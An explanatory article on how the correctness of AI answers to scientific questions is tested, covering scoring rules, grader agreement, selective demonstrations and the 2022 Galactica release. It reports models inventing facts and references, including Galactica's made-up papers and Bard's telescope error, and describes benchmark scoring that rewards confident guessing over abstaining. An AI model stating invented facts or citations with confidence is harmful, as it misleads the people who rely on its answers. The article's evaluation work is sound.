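# Testing whether AI answers to scientific questions are correct: demonstrations, benchmarks, expert review and adversarial questions

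## What it means for a scientific answer to be correct, and how answers are scored

Testing whether AI systems answer scientific questions correctly is a branch of AI evaluation. The systems are chatbots, search assistants and research tools that run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. People consult them on everything from drug doses to particle physics. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counts 40 million people a day who use it for health questions, according to Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*

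Evidence about whether an AI system answers scientific questions correctly comes from several sources. Its maker may publish selected examples. Researchers may run a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions and a set way of scoring the answers. Specialists may review answers in their own field. *Independent testers*, who do not work for the maker, may choose their own questions. A system is often more accurate on the questions its maker shows or tests than on the questions users ask, and the difference is its *reliability gap*. Some of the gap comes from the choice of questions, and some from what testers count as "correct", because two testers can check different things in the same answer and report very different scores.

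### How a language model produces an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters to better predict a huge collection of text. This training aims for a plausible continuation, not a true one (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*), and when the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation still looks fluent and confident. Later training favours responses that people rate highly, but raters can also prefer a wrong answer that looks convincing. Many systems search before they answer. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input alongside the question.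 The model still writes its answer by predicting one word after another, so it can misreport an accurate paper. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* distinguishes errors about the world from failures to follow the instructions or documents that the model received.

A *hallucination* is a fluent statement or reference that the model made up. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout in May 2025, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

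*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of that work, explains which facts models are most likely to get wrong. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it has no way to infer a birthday that it has not seen often enough in training. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues proved that after the initial training on text, the hallucination rate for a type of fact should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss national capitals, which appear often. This lower bound holds even when the training text contains no mistakes, but it does not cover the later stages of training, which reduce such errors.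 Much of science is more like birthdays than capitals in this respect, including details such as the sample size of a minor trial or the melting point of an obscure compound.

### Five things a test may check

Suppose someone asks what killed the dinosaurs, and how. Here is an invented answer:

> An asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. It struck at Chicxulub in Mexico and left a crater about 20 kilometres wide. Volcanic eruptions in India may also have contributed (Marlow and Okafor, 2014).

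| What a test may check | The dinosaur answer |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | Passes: most geologists accept the impact as the main cause. |
| Is each statement true? | Fails: the crater is roughly 180 kilometres wide. |
| Is anything needed missing? | Fails: the question asked how, and the answer gives no mechanism. |
| Does the cited source exist, and does it support the statement? | Fails: the paper is an invention. |
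| Does the stated certainty fit the evidence? | Passes: "may" suits a dispute that geologists have not settled. |

The reference fails, although the sentence before it is sound. An answer can also cite a real paper for a claim that the paper does not make. If the last sentence had read "Volcanic eruptions certainly played no part", the response would have failed the certainty check too, although its final answer would still have been right.

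Success on one check is weak evidence of success on another. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SurveyBench, a test of AI-written literature surveys on 20 topics. SurveyBench rates each survey's content and also quizzes a language model that can use only passages from the survey to answer. Surveys by DeepResearch scored higher than those by LLM×MapReduce-V2 for content (4.42 versus 4.20 out of 5) but lower on topic-specific quiz questions (1.97 versus 3.19 out of 10).

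The name of a score can also mislead. In AutoSurvey, a system that writes surveys, "citation recall" is the share of sentences with citations that the cited sources support, though the name suggests the share of important papers that a survey cites. Each kind of score also needs its own check. Zhang and colleagues point out that expert agreement with a benchmark's content scores does not validate its citation scores.

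### Precision, recall and F1

A test of long answers usually starts by splitting each answer into *atomic facts*, statements that each contain one piece of information, so that a reviewer can check them separately. The dinosaur answer contains five: the impact caused the extinction, it happened 66 million years ago, it was at Chicxulub, the crater is 20 kilometres wide, and Indian eruptions may have contributed. Four of these are correct, but the crater width is wrong.

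Suppose the *reference answer*, the one the benchmark treats as correct, lists eight facts. Four are the ones the model got right. The other four describe the mechanism: dust and soot blocked sunlight, the surface cooled, plants and plankton stopped growing, and food chains collapsed.

- *Factual precision* is the share of the answer's facts that the trusted source supports: 4 of 5, or 0.80.
- *Factual recall* is the share of the needed facts that the answer contains: 4 of 8, or 0.50.
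- *Factual F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.80 ÷ 1.30, or about 0.62.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A reply that said only "An asteroid impact caused it" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1 in 8, so its F1 would be 0.22, while the ordinary average would be 0.56. An exam-style test that asked only for the cause would give full marks to both replies.

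This kind of precision measures whether the source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. Under a strict count, an answer loses marks for adding a true fact that the source omits, or for correctly updating a source that is out of date. Jung and colleagues, who score answers against systematic reviews of medical evidence, openly accept this limitation. They define correctness relative to the review and make a further deduction for statements that contradict it.

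### Scoring certainty

A language model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates this with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Most benchmarks do not reward calibration. They give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so "I don't know" scores the same as a confident wrong answer, and guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

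The remedy that Kalai and colleagues favour, penalising wrong answers, has long been used in school examinations. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −*L*, and an abstention scores 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, a guess has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). With no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. With a penalty of 1, that chance must exceed 50%, and with a penalty of 3, it must exceed 75%. They add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it.

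The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. When researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. They also had four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, generate two answers to each question and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced both wrong answers and accuracy for every model, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy has a reason not to use this method.

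This kind of scoring tests whether a model abstains when it should. Someone who knows the evidence still has to judge whether a "may" or "probably" in the middle of a paragraph fits that evidence.

### Contamination and leakage

A correct answer proves little if the model had access to the reference answer. *Contamination* means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. *Leakage* means that the model found the reference answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

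Leakage matters most for *deep research agents*, systems that search and read many sources and then write a report with citations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical question sets. For MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, the agent could find answers to nearly a quarter of the questions on the web. It scored 97.5% on questions where it had found the answer, and 84.4% on those where its search had turned up only web addresses connected with the benchmark. This gap measures the effect of leakage only if the two groups of questions were equally hard. Across the six question sets, the team estimated that leakage inflated overall scores by up to 4%.

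Test designers can keep questions or answers private and switch off internet access when the task does not need it. Both precautions appear in *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments.

### Three kinds of grader

A *grader* decides whether an answer matches the reference answer. The grader can be a rule-based program, an *LLM judge* (a language model that marks another model's output), or a human expert. A rule-based program follows a fixed procedure, such as checking for the letter C or for a number within 1% of the expected value. An LLM judge or a human expert often works from a *rubric*, an expert-written list of points that a good answer should contain or avoid.

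The form of the question largely determines whether software or people score the answer. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for testing AI research assistants at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses software to verify multiple-choice answers and either software or people to assess open-ended ones. When researchers bring their own problems, some without known solutions, people analyse the responses in detail. A fourth kind of test collects judgements from many researchers as they work and uses software only to summarise them.

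Programs cost little to run and give the same verdict every time, but they cannot mark a paragraph of reasoning. LLM judges can do this at scale, though *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that they may favour long answers and accept errors that are fluently written. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that made this comparison. Agreement between judge and expert ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83.

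### Agreement beyond chance

A figure like 0.83 is hard to read without knowing how often the graders would have agreed by luck. Say two reviewers judge the same 100 answers separately:

| | Reviewer B: right | Reviewer B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Reviewer A: wrong** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 answers, so raw agreement is 0.80. But each reviewer says "right" 80 times out of 100. If both handed out verdicts at random at that rate, they would both say "right" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the answers and both say "wrong" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. *Cohen's kappa* divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

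κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 ÷ 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On the conventional scale, which *NormasTCU* (2026) applies to human and LLM graders, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair". The methodologist McHugh thought the usual labels too generous for clinical laboratories and calls 0.21 to 0.39 "minimal", according to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability in the context of “Sysmex UN2000 detection of protein/creatinine ratio …”*

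The same raw agreement can go with a much higher kappa, as in one study in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that reports raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, which implies chance agreement of only about 0.51. Chance agreement rises as verdicts become more lopsided, so kappa can be low even for careful reviewers. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) had this problem with experts who agreed on 92.6% of labels, most of them "correct", and also reported an adjusted kappa. For two possible verdicts, the adjusted version sets chance agreement at 0.5, which would raise kappa in the example above from 0.375 to 0.60. Gwet's AC1, which is also less affected by lopsided verdicts, would give 0.71, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret unless the statistic is named.

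Disagreement among experts limits how high these numbers can go. When Jung and colleagues had two experts judge whether a medical review supported each statement in an answer, raw agreement was 0.691 and kappa was 0.519. Their LLM judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Individual annotators are not fully consistent either. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators who saw the same question twice, knowingly or not, gave the same rating 82% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.69, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

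## What a set of selected examples can and cannot show

A benchmark score counts every answer, right or wrong. In a product demonstration, the maker shows the system's replies to a few *curated prompts*, which are questions the maker chose, usually after seeing how the system answers them. A good reply to a curated prompt proves that the system can give a good answer, but it is weak evidence of how often the system does so.

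### Choosing among attempts

Chatbots usually pick each word with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Fortune (2023) gave Google's chatbot Bard practice maths questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Bard got 50% to 75% of them wrong, but it sometimes gave the right answer when asked again.

Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and its maker asks eight questions, once each. The chance of eight right answers is 0.7⁸, or about 0.06. If the maker instead asks each question five times and shows the best answer, a question will have no right answer to show only if all five attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. The chance of showing eight right answers is then (1 − 0.0024)⁸, or about 0.98.

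| Accuracy of the system | Chance of eight right answers, one attempt each | Chance of eight right answers, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.004 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.43 | More than 0.99 |

With one attempt per question, a perfect set is about 110 times as likely from the 90% system as from the 50% system, so it is strong evidence for the better one. When each answer shown is the best of five attempts, a perfect set is only 1.3 times as likely from the 90% system, so the audience learns almost nothing about which system it is watching.

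These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but they often aren't. A model that has learned the wrong melting point for a compound may give it every time. In the extreme case, the system answers 70% of questions correctly on every attempt and the rest incorrectly on every attempt, so repeating a question doesn't help. The maker can still replace the questions. If it tries 20 questions and needs only eight good answers, it will succeed more than 99% of the time.

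At OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, a presenter openly chose among the model's attempts at a task. He pasted the same request for a French-learning app into several browser tabs and advised viewers to do the same and keep the version they preferred, according to the transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*. This works for an app because anyone can see whether the buttons work. But someone who asks a scientific question usually does not know the answer, so they cannot tell which of several attempts is correct.

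### The mix of questions

Even with one attempt per question, the choice of questions can change the score. Suppose a system is right on 95% of textbook questions and 60% of specialist ones. If the maker's examples are 90% textbook questions and 10% specialist, accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If a research group's questions are 30% textbook and 70% specialist, accuracy is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%. The scores differ by 21 percentage points, although the system is the same and nobody has hidden a wrong answer.

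Real results can depend on the mix in the same way. In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), radiologists compared chest X-ray reports by Med-Gemini, a family of models Google adapted for medicine, with the original human reports for 300 cases from India. They rated the AI report as equal or better for 96% of normal cases and 65% of abnormal ones. The combined figure was 75%, because about two-thirds of the ratings were for abnormal cases. If the same rates held in a clinic where 90% of X-rays were normal, the combined figure would be 93%.

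The wording of a question can also change the answer. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) describes a test by Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University. She showed a rib X-ray to MedGemma, a later Google model, and gave the patient's age and gender, and the model identified the problem. When she left out those details and asked only what it saw in the X-ray, it described a normal chest. A demonstration could have presented either reply as typical of the model.

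Viewers of a demonstration have to guess how the system will do on their own questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people predicting where else a model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong. The predictions followed consistent patterns but did not match the models' strengths well. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them. An impressive demonstration may therefore lead people to rely on a system where it is weak.

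### What an error-free sample can rule out

Suppose an independent tester draws 30 answers at random from everything a system has produced and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is about one in ten or eleven answers. With 300 error-free answers, the limit is about 1%. With eight, the size of the demonstration above, it is 31%.

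Medical researchers have the same problem when they see no side effects in a trial. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", puts the upper limit on the side-effect rate at 3 ÷ *n* for *n* patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For AI answers, this means asking whether the person who checked them knew enough to notice a mistake.

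The limit holds only if the tester draws the answers at random. If each attempt has probability *p* of being wrong and the maker shows the best of five independent attempts, the chance that a displayed answer is wrong is *p*⁵. Thirty error-free answers then show only that *p*⁵ is below 9.5%, so *p* could be as high as 62%. With 300, *p* could still be as high as 40%. If the maker can also discard any question, there is no upper limit on the error rate, because even a system that is wrong 99% of the time will eventually produce enough right answers for a demonstration.

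*Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime. If 99% of a city's residents say they have had no burglary, burglaries are probably rare, but this is much less certain if only 10% say so and the rest do not reply. The answers left out of a demonstration are like the missing replies, except that the demonstration's maker chose which ones to leave out, possibly because they were wrong.

A random sample gives an estimate of the error rate only for the mix of questions it was drawn from. If an AI answers 300 textbook questions without error, its error rate on specialist questions could still be high.

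### Demonstrations that contained errors

AI developers have sometimes included wrong answers in their own demonstrations without noticing. In February 2023, Google introduced Bard with an advertisement in which a user asked what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. Two of Bard's three answers were correct, according to *James Webb Space Telescope question costs Google $100 billion*. The third, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, was wrong. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such image in 2004, 17 years before the Webb telescope's launch.

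Windows Central's *Google fumbles Bard AI with a glaring error* reports that astrophysicists pointed out the mistake in replies to Google's post on Twitter. Payload, a space-industry news site, noted that the Webb telescope had taken the first images of one particular planet, HIP 65426 b, so the false claim was close to a true one. Shares in Google's parent company fell by nearly 8%. In *A robot’s $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023), a Google spokesperson said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was starting that week with its Trusted Tester programme.

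The error in Google's Med-Gemini demonstration was harder to spot. The 2024 paper printed two AI-written reports on head CT scans, one as an example of a correct report and the other of an incorrect one. The "correct" report included an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood). The brain has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, but no basilar ganglia. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication.

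Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google. According to The Verge, Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in its launch post without saying so. After Moore criticised this publicly, the company restored the original wording and added a caption describing "basilar" as a common mis-transcription that the model had learned from its training data. Google argues that the system found real damage that the first radiologist missed, which would mean that only the term was wrong. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was much more likely to be a hallucination than a typo. Whatever its cause, the edit was also a problem, because for a time readers saw an example that the system had not produced.

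In the paper, a radiologist graded Med-Gemini's reports on 92 head scans and found 53% clinically acceptable, but only 17% as good as or better than the original reports. Google's launch post, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), reported that more than half would have led to the same care and that further validation was needed, but it omitted the 17% and showed only the successful scan. The paper showed one right and one wrong example, which happened to give a fair impression of the 53%.

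At the GPT-5 launch, soon after OpenAI had compared the model to a PhD-level expert, a presenter asked it for a refresher on the Bernoulli effect and the shape of aeroplane wings. GPT-5's answer was right that faster-moving air has lower pressure, but it also said that air moves faster over the top of a wing because it has to travel farther in the same amount of time. NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* lists this among the most widely circulated incorrect explanations of lift. Nothing forces the two streams of air to meet at the back of the wing, and the air above gets there first, as NASA explains in a passage quoted in AVweb's *Theories Of Lift*. The presenter called the reply "a high quality answer". Within hours, users of the forum Hacker News were criticising the demonstration in detail, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus.

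Selectors can remove only the errors they recognise. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time and the maker's staff notice nine in ten of its wrong answers. If they show the first answer that looks right to them, about 4% of the answers shown will be wrong (0.03 ÷ 0.73). The chance of at least one error in a set of eight is then nearly 30%. The remaining errors are likely to be plausible ones, such as a familiar but false explanation of how wings produce lift.

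A mistake in a demonstration does not reveal the error rate either. Critics who post a model's worst answers are also selecting examples, and a system that is right 99% of the time will still give many wrong answers if millions of people use it. The mistakes do show that the maker's checks did not catch them.

### What demonstrations are good for

Demonstrations teach people what they can ask for and how to ask it, which they can't learn from a benchmark score. They also give outsiders something specific to check. Moore could spot the erroneous term "basilar ganglia" because Google had published the whole report, and he could not have found it from a score of 53% alone. A public trial, in which anyone can ask a question, exposes a system to far more scrutiny, as Meta found in 2022 with its science model Galactica.

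One good example can show that something is possible. According to Google, Med-Gemini was the first system based on a language model to write a report directly from a full three-dimensional scan, and a single sound report is relevant evidence for that claim. Selection matters even less when anyone can verify the result. A valid mathematical proof remains valid even if the model failed 50 times before finding it, though a mathematician who wants to use the model would want to know about the failures.

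A set of selected examples can include failures and still show what a model does well. Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes, Math Puzzles* describes a collection of case studies in which researchers took their own problems to GPT-5. Some report that the model was wrong or had found a faster route to a known result, while others report progress on new work. The collection does not measure how often GPT-5 helps scientists, but it gives them a better idea of what to expect than a list of successes would.

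### What a maker should disclose

A demonstration becomes much more informative when its maker explains how it chose the prompts, how many attempts it made and which failures it left out. Here is what such a note might look like for an invented system:

> Before testing, we asked 12 marine biologists for 40 questions from their own work. We put each question to version 3.2 five times, with web search on. Two outside specialists marked all 200 answers and accepted 132. The system gave no correct answer to nine of the questions. We show the best answers to eight questions here and publish the other answers in full.

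The eight examples might all be perfect, but the system was right 66% of the time on questions that working specialists asked. It failed all five attempts at nine of the 40 questions. If every attempt had an independent 66% chance of success, five failures in a row would happen on fewer than one question in 200. Some questions are therefore beyond the system, and asking them again will probably not help.

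The version and settings belong in the note because they can change the answer. In United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem*, the writer asked GPT-5, inside Microsoft's office software, to solve 10.9 = *x* + 10.11, and the result depended on the mode. The exact wording of each prompt belongs in the note for the same reason, as in Gichoya's rib X-ray example.

A maker that does not want to publish every answer can fix a set of questions in advance, pick some at random, ask each one once and show whatever answers come back. Eight examples would still be a small sample, but the error limits above would apply to them. A live event is not a substitute for this, because the presenters may have tried the same prompt many times before the one attempt the audience sees.

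## Galactica in 2022: strong benchmark scores and three days of public questions

On 15 November 2022, Meta, Facebook's owner, opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science. Visitors could type in a question or a title and get an answer, an encyclopedia article or a literature review. Scientists soon began posting examples of false and invented results that Galactica had produced, and Meta closed the demonstration on 17 November, its third day. Meta had published Galactica's benchmark scores the same week, so we can compare them with what independent testers found.

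### How Meta built the model

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) built Galactica, a family of five language models, to help researchers cope with a literature too large to read. The largest had 120 billion parameters. The team wanted to know whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection of text could work as well as the huge, loosely filtered collections of web pages that other large models of the time mainly learned from. They trained Galactica on 106 billion tokens (words or word fragments). About 83% came from 48 million scientific papers, though the team had only the abstracts for some 40 million of these. The rest was mostly computer code, encyclopedias, textbooks, and databases of proteins and chemical compounds.

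The team put special markers around the references in the training papers, so the model learned to predict references the same way it predicts any other text. Given a sentence that needs a citation, Galactica generates a title and an author's surname from memory. Unlike later systems that search before they answer, it has no list of real papers to check the citation against. Taylor and colleagues saw a strong case for adding a search step but left it to future work.

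### The published scores

The largest model beat its rivals on several tests:

| Test | Task | Galactica | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX equations | Write a formula, given its name | 68.2% | GPT-3: 49.0% |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 20.4% | PaLM: 8.8% |
| PubMedQA | Answer a research question from an abstract | 77.6% | Previous best: 72.2% |
| MedMCQA | Answer multiple-choice medical exam questions | 52.9% | Previous best: 41.0% |

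The equation test, named after the LaTeX notation for typesetting formulas, used 434 popular equations. The team marked the answers by hand because an equation can have several correct forms. Accuracy ranged from 83.5% in mathematics to 36.4% in economics. The researchers had also used this test during development to find gaps in the training text and decide what to add, so the overall score of 68.2% may overstate the model's accuracy on equations outside the set.

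The medical scores also need caution, because Taylor and colleagues had mixed practice questions into the training text, including 180,894 from MedMCQA and 495 from PubMedQA. These came from each benchmark's training portion, so this was not contamination, but the model had been trained on the format. The paper labels such results "in-domain". The previous record holders had also been trained for the tests, so it is reasonable to compare Galactica with them. On MedQA-USMLE, a set of American medical licensing questions that the team did not use for practice, Galactica scored 44.4%, about level with the best specialised model.

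Chinchilla, a general model from DeepMind, did better than Galactica on most subjects in MMLU, a collection of exams. The paper's main comparison covers 19 subjects, mostly in science and mathematics, and Chinchilla was ahead in 12. It was also ahead in all 37 additional subjects in an appendix, including law, history and medicine. Chinchilla had some help, because it saw five example questions with answers before each test question and Galactica saw none.

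Galactica's published scores gave little reason to expect reliable articles. On MATH, it more than doubled the score of PaLM, a much larger Google model, but still got four problems in five wrong. Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text, scored higher, at 33.6%. Galactica also got nearly a third of the equations wrong, and an encyclopedia article contains many facts of that kind. If each of ten facts had a 68.2% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten would be right about 2% of the time. This is only an illustration, because recalling a formula is a different task from writing an article.

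### References and misconceptions

The paper already contained evidence about false references, which users would soon complain about. The team took 1,869 passages from scientific papers, cut each one off just before a reference, and had the model supply it. Galactica named the right paper 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search program tested. In another test, the model had to name the paper that introduced a scientific concept, such as the Breit-Wigner distribution in physics. It was right for 69.1% of 110 concepts, compared with 17.3% for the best search program.

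When a search program fails, it returns a real paper that is the wrong one. A language model can also return a paper that does not exist. The appendix shows how often this happened with a 6.7-billion-parameter model, which had to name the papers that introduced 4,735 machine-learning datasets:

| Number of times other papers cite the correct paper | Right | Wrong paper | Invented paper |
|---|---|---|---|
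| Once | 1.4% | 36.1% | 62.5% |
| 10 to 24 times | 25.7% | 37.5% | 36.8% |
| 500 times or more | 81.8% | 12.1% | 6.1% |

The pattern fits the later theory of Kalai and colleagues about facts that appear only once in the training data. Training the model to cite papers by code number instead of title prevented most of the invented references. For papers with a single citation, it cut the share of invented references from 62.5% to 11.5%, but the share of correct ones also fell, from 1.4% to 0.5%, and nearly all the rest pointed to the wrong paper. The Galactica team chose titles because they were more accurate overall. The 120-billion-parameter model probably invented fewer references, since accuracy rose with size in every citation test, but the paper doesn't report its share of invented references.

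Taylor and colleagues also tested Galactica on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects where people often hold false beliefs. On the multiple-choice version, it answered 26% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% for Meta's OPT and 19% for BLOOM, both general models. The team acknowledged that this was "still low". They had hoped that better training text, mostly scientific papers, would produce a better model, but on this test it helped only a little.

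### What the paper did not measure

Visitors to the website could generate literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes, according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). The Galactica paper reports no test of whether such documents were accurate. Its question-answering tests checked the final answer, and its citation tests checked whether the model had named the right paper. Neither kind of test can detect false statements, missing facts or an overconfident tone in a generated article.

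The team did score some free-form text. They compared the model's descriptions of proteins with database entries using ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts share the same words in the same order. A description can score well and still get an important fact wrong. They also used a program to look for toxic language in short continuations of 5,000 prompts. Galactica did better than other models on this test, which did not check whether the text was true.

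In their section on limitations, Taylor and colleagues wrote of language models that "we need assurances that their generations are correct and factual". They called such checks critical for any production use, but Meta opened the website without them.

### What users asked and what they got

*Experiment with GALACTICA* (Davis, 2022) is one of the more careful records of Galactica's answers. On the opening day, Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked Galactica for encyclopedia articles on two scientific topics and listed what was right and wrong in each.

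The first request was for an article on an experiment to measure the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity. Galactica instead produced an article on Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested general relativity. The article correctly named the two effects that the satellite measured and the physicist who proposed it, Leonard Schiff. It included a warning not to confuse the satellite with Gravity Probe B, which is the same satellite. It gave 1962 as the year of Schiff's doctorate, which he received in 1937. It also stated that NASA cancelled an earlier mission, Gravity Probe A, in 1966, but that mission flew in 1976.

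Davis also asked for an article on the transit of Venus, when the planet passes directly between the Earth and the Sun. The article opened with a correct definition but put the first recorded transit in 362 BC, about two thousand years before the invention of the telescope, which observers would have needed. It put the last one in 1882, although a picture caption in the same article mentioned the transit of 2004. A long list of dates included seven different years in the 1620s, but transits come in pairs eight years apart, with more than a century between pairs.

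In one of the best-known examples, Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, had Galactica complete a sentence about how many spacecraft had flown past Pluto. It wrote that Pluto had received more flybys than any other body in the solar system, including 17 by the New Horizons probe. New Horizons flew past once, in July 2015, and no other spacecraft has visited. Shane also asked for the maximum power of a room-temperature microwave laser, and the model's answer, about 11 watts, was roughly a billion times too high.

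Shane ran these tests after Meta had closed the website, using a smaller version of Galactica that was still available elsewhere. It had 1.3 billion parameters and scored 20.5% on the equation test, against 68.2% for the largest model. Shane pointed out the difference in size but thought the results were typical of what others had found. A Galactica model did produce the 17 flybys, but the largest one might have written something different.

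Other researchers tested the model on their own specialities. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, wrote of his tests: "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative." Some of the papers Galactica cited to him did not exist, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). In The Conversation, academics wrote that when they asked for explanations of technical concepts from their fields, the answers used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms.

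Many of the most widely shared examples were stranger. MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022) mentions a Galactica article on the history of bears in space. In *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues (2022) describe Galactica's papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, including a review of invented studies in which the glass helped pigs gain weight. JPxG and colleagues also asked Galactica for an article about The Signpost, the newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors that they write for. They found the writing as good as a person's, but the article falsely said that The Signpost had started out in print.

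The site also withheld answers to requests about AIDS, an ordinary subject for medical research, and displayed a message that the query had not passed Meta's content filters.

### The makers' replies

Meta said it had "paused" the demonstration, thanked people for trying it, and left the models available to researchers who wanted to reproduce the results. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether people were happy now that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it."

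LeCun's more serious argument was that Galactica was a demonstration, not a finished product, and was meant to help scientists write, much as a driving assistant helps a driver who is still in charge. The comparison is reasonable for an author who knows the subject and checks every line. But on the opening day LeCun had written that, given some text, Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", which did not prepare people for a tool that needed constant correction.

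The website carried warnings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica*, a critical commentary from the same week, credits Meta with including a section on the model's limitations. Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, later counted four disclaimers about hallucinations, in an account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

In that account (Willison, 2023), Taylor explained that the team had eight people, about a tenth of the usual number for such a project. It was overstretched and released a base model "without checks". A base model has had its initial training on text but has not yet been trained to respond as people want. The team also hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask a language model, to help with that later training. Taylor thought journalists had instead asked about things outside the model's domain, but added that "we should have known better".

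Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, also thought the company had misjudged the release. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), she called Galactica a research project with a low-key launch and said people had treated it as a product for writing their papers. Meta withdrew it so that nobody would be misled, and learned to publish a guide to responsible use with later models. Pineau also maintained that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The TruthfulQA scores give this some support, but Galactica led by only a few percentage points, on multiple-choice questions. The paper does not compare how often Galactica and other models made up facts when writing an article.

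Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online, took a position between the two camps. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022), he praised the research and Meta's quick response to criticism, and asked people to be less hostile to the team. But he would have preferred a more thorough assessment of benefits and harms before the demonstration opened. He also suspected that general distrust of Meta had made the reaction harsher, since other companies had released models with few safeguards and met little criticism.

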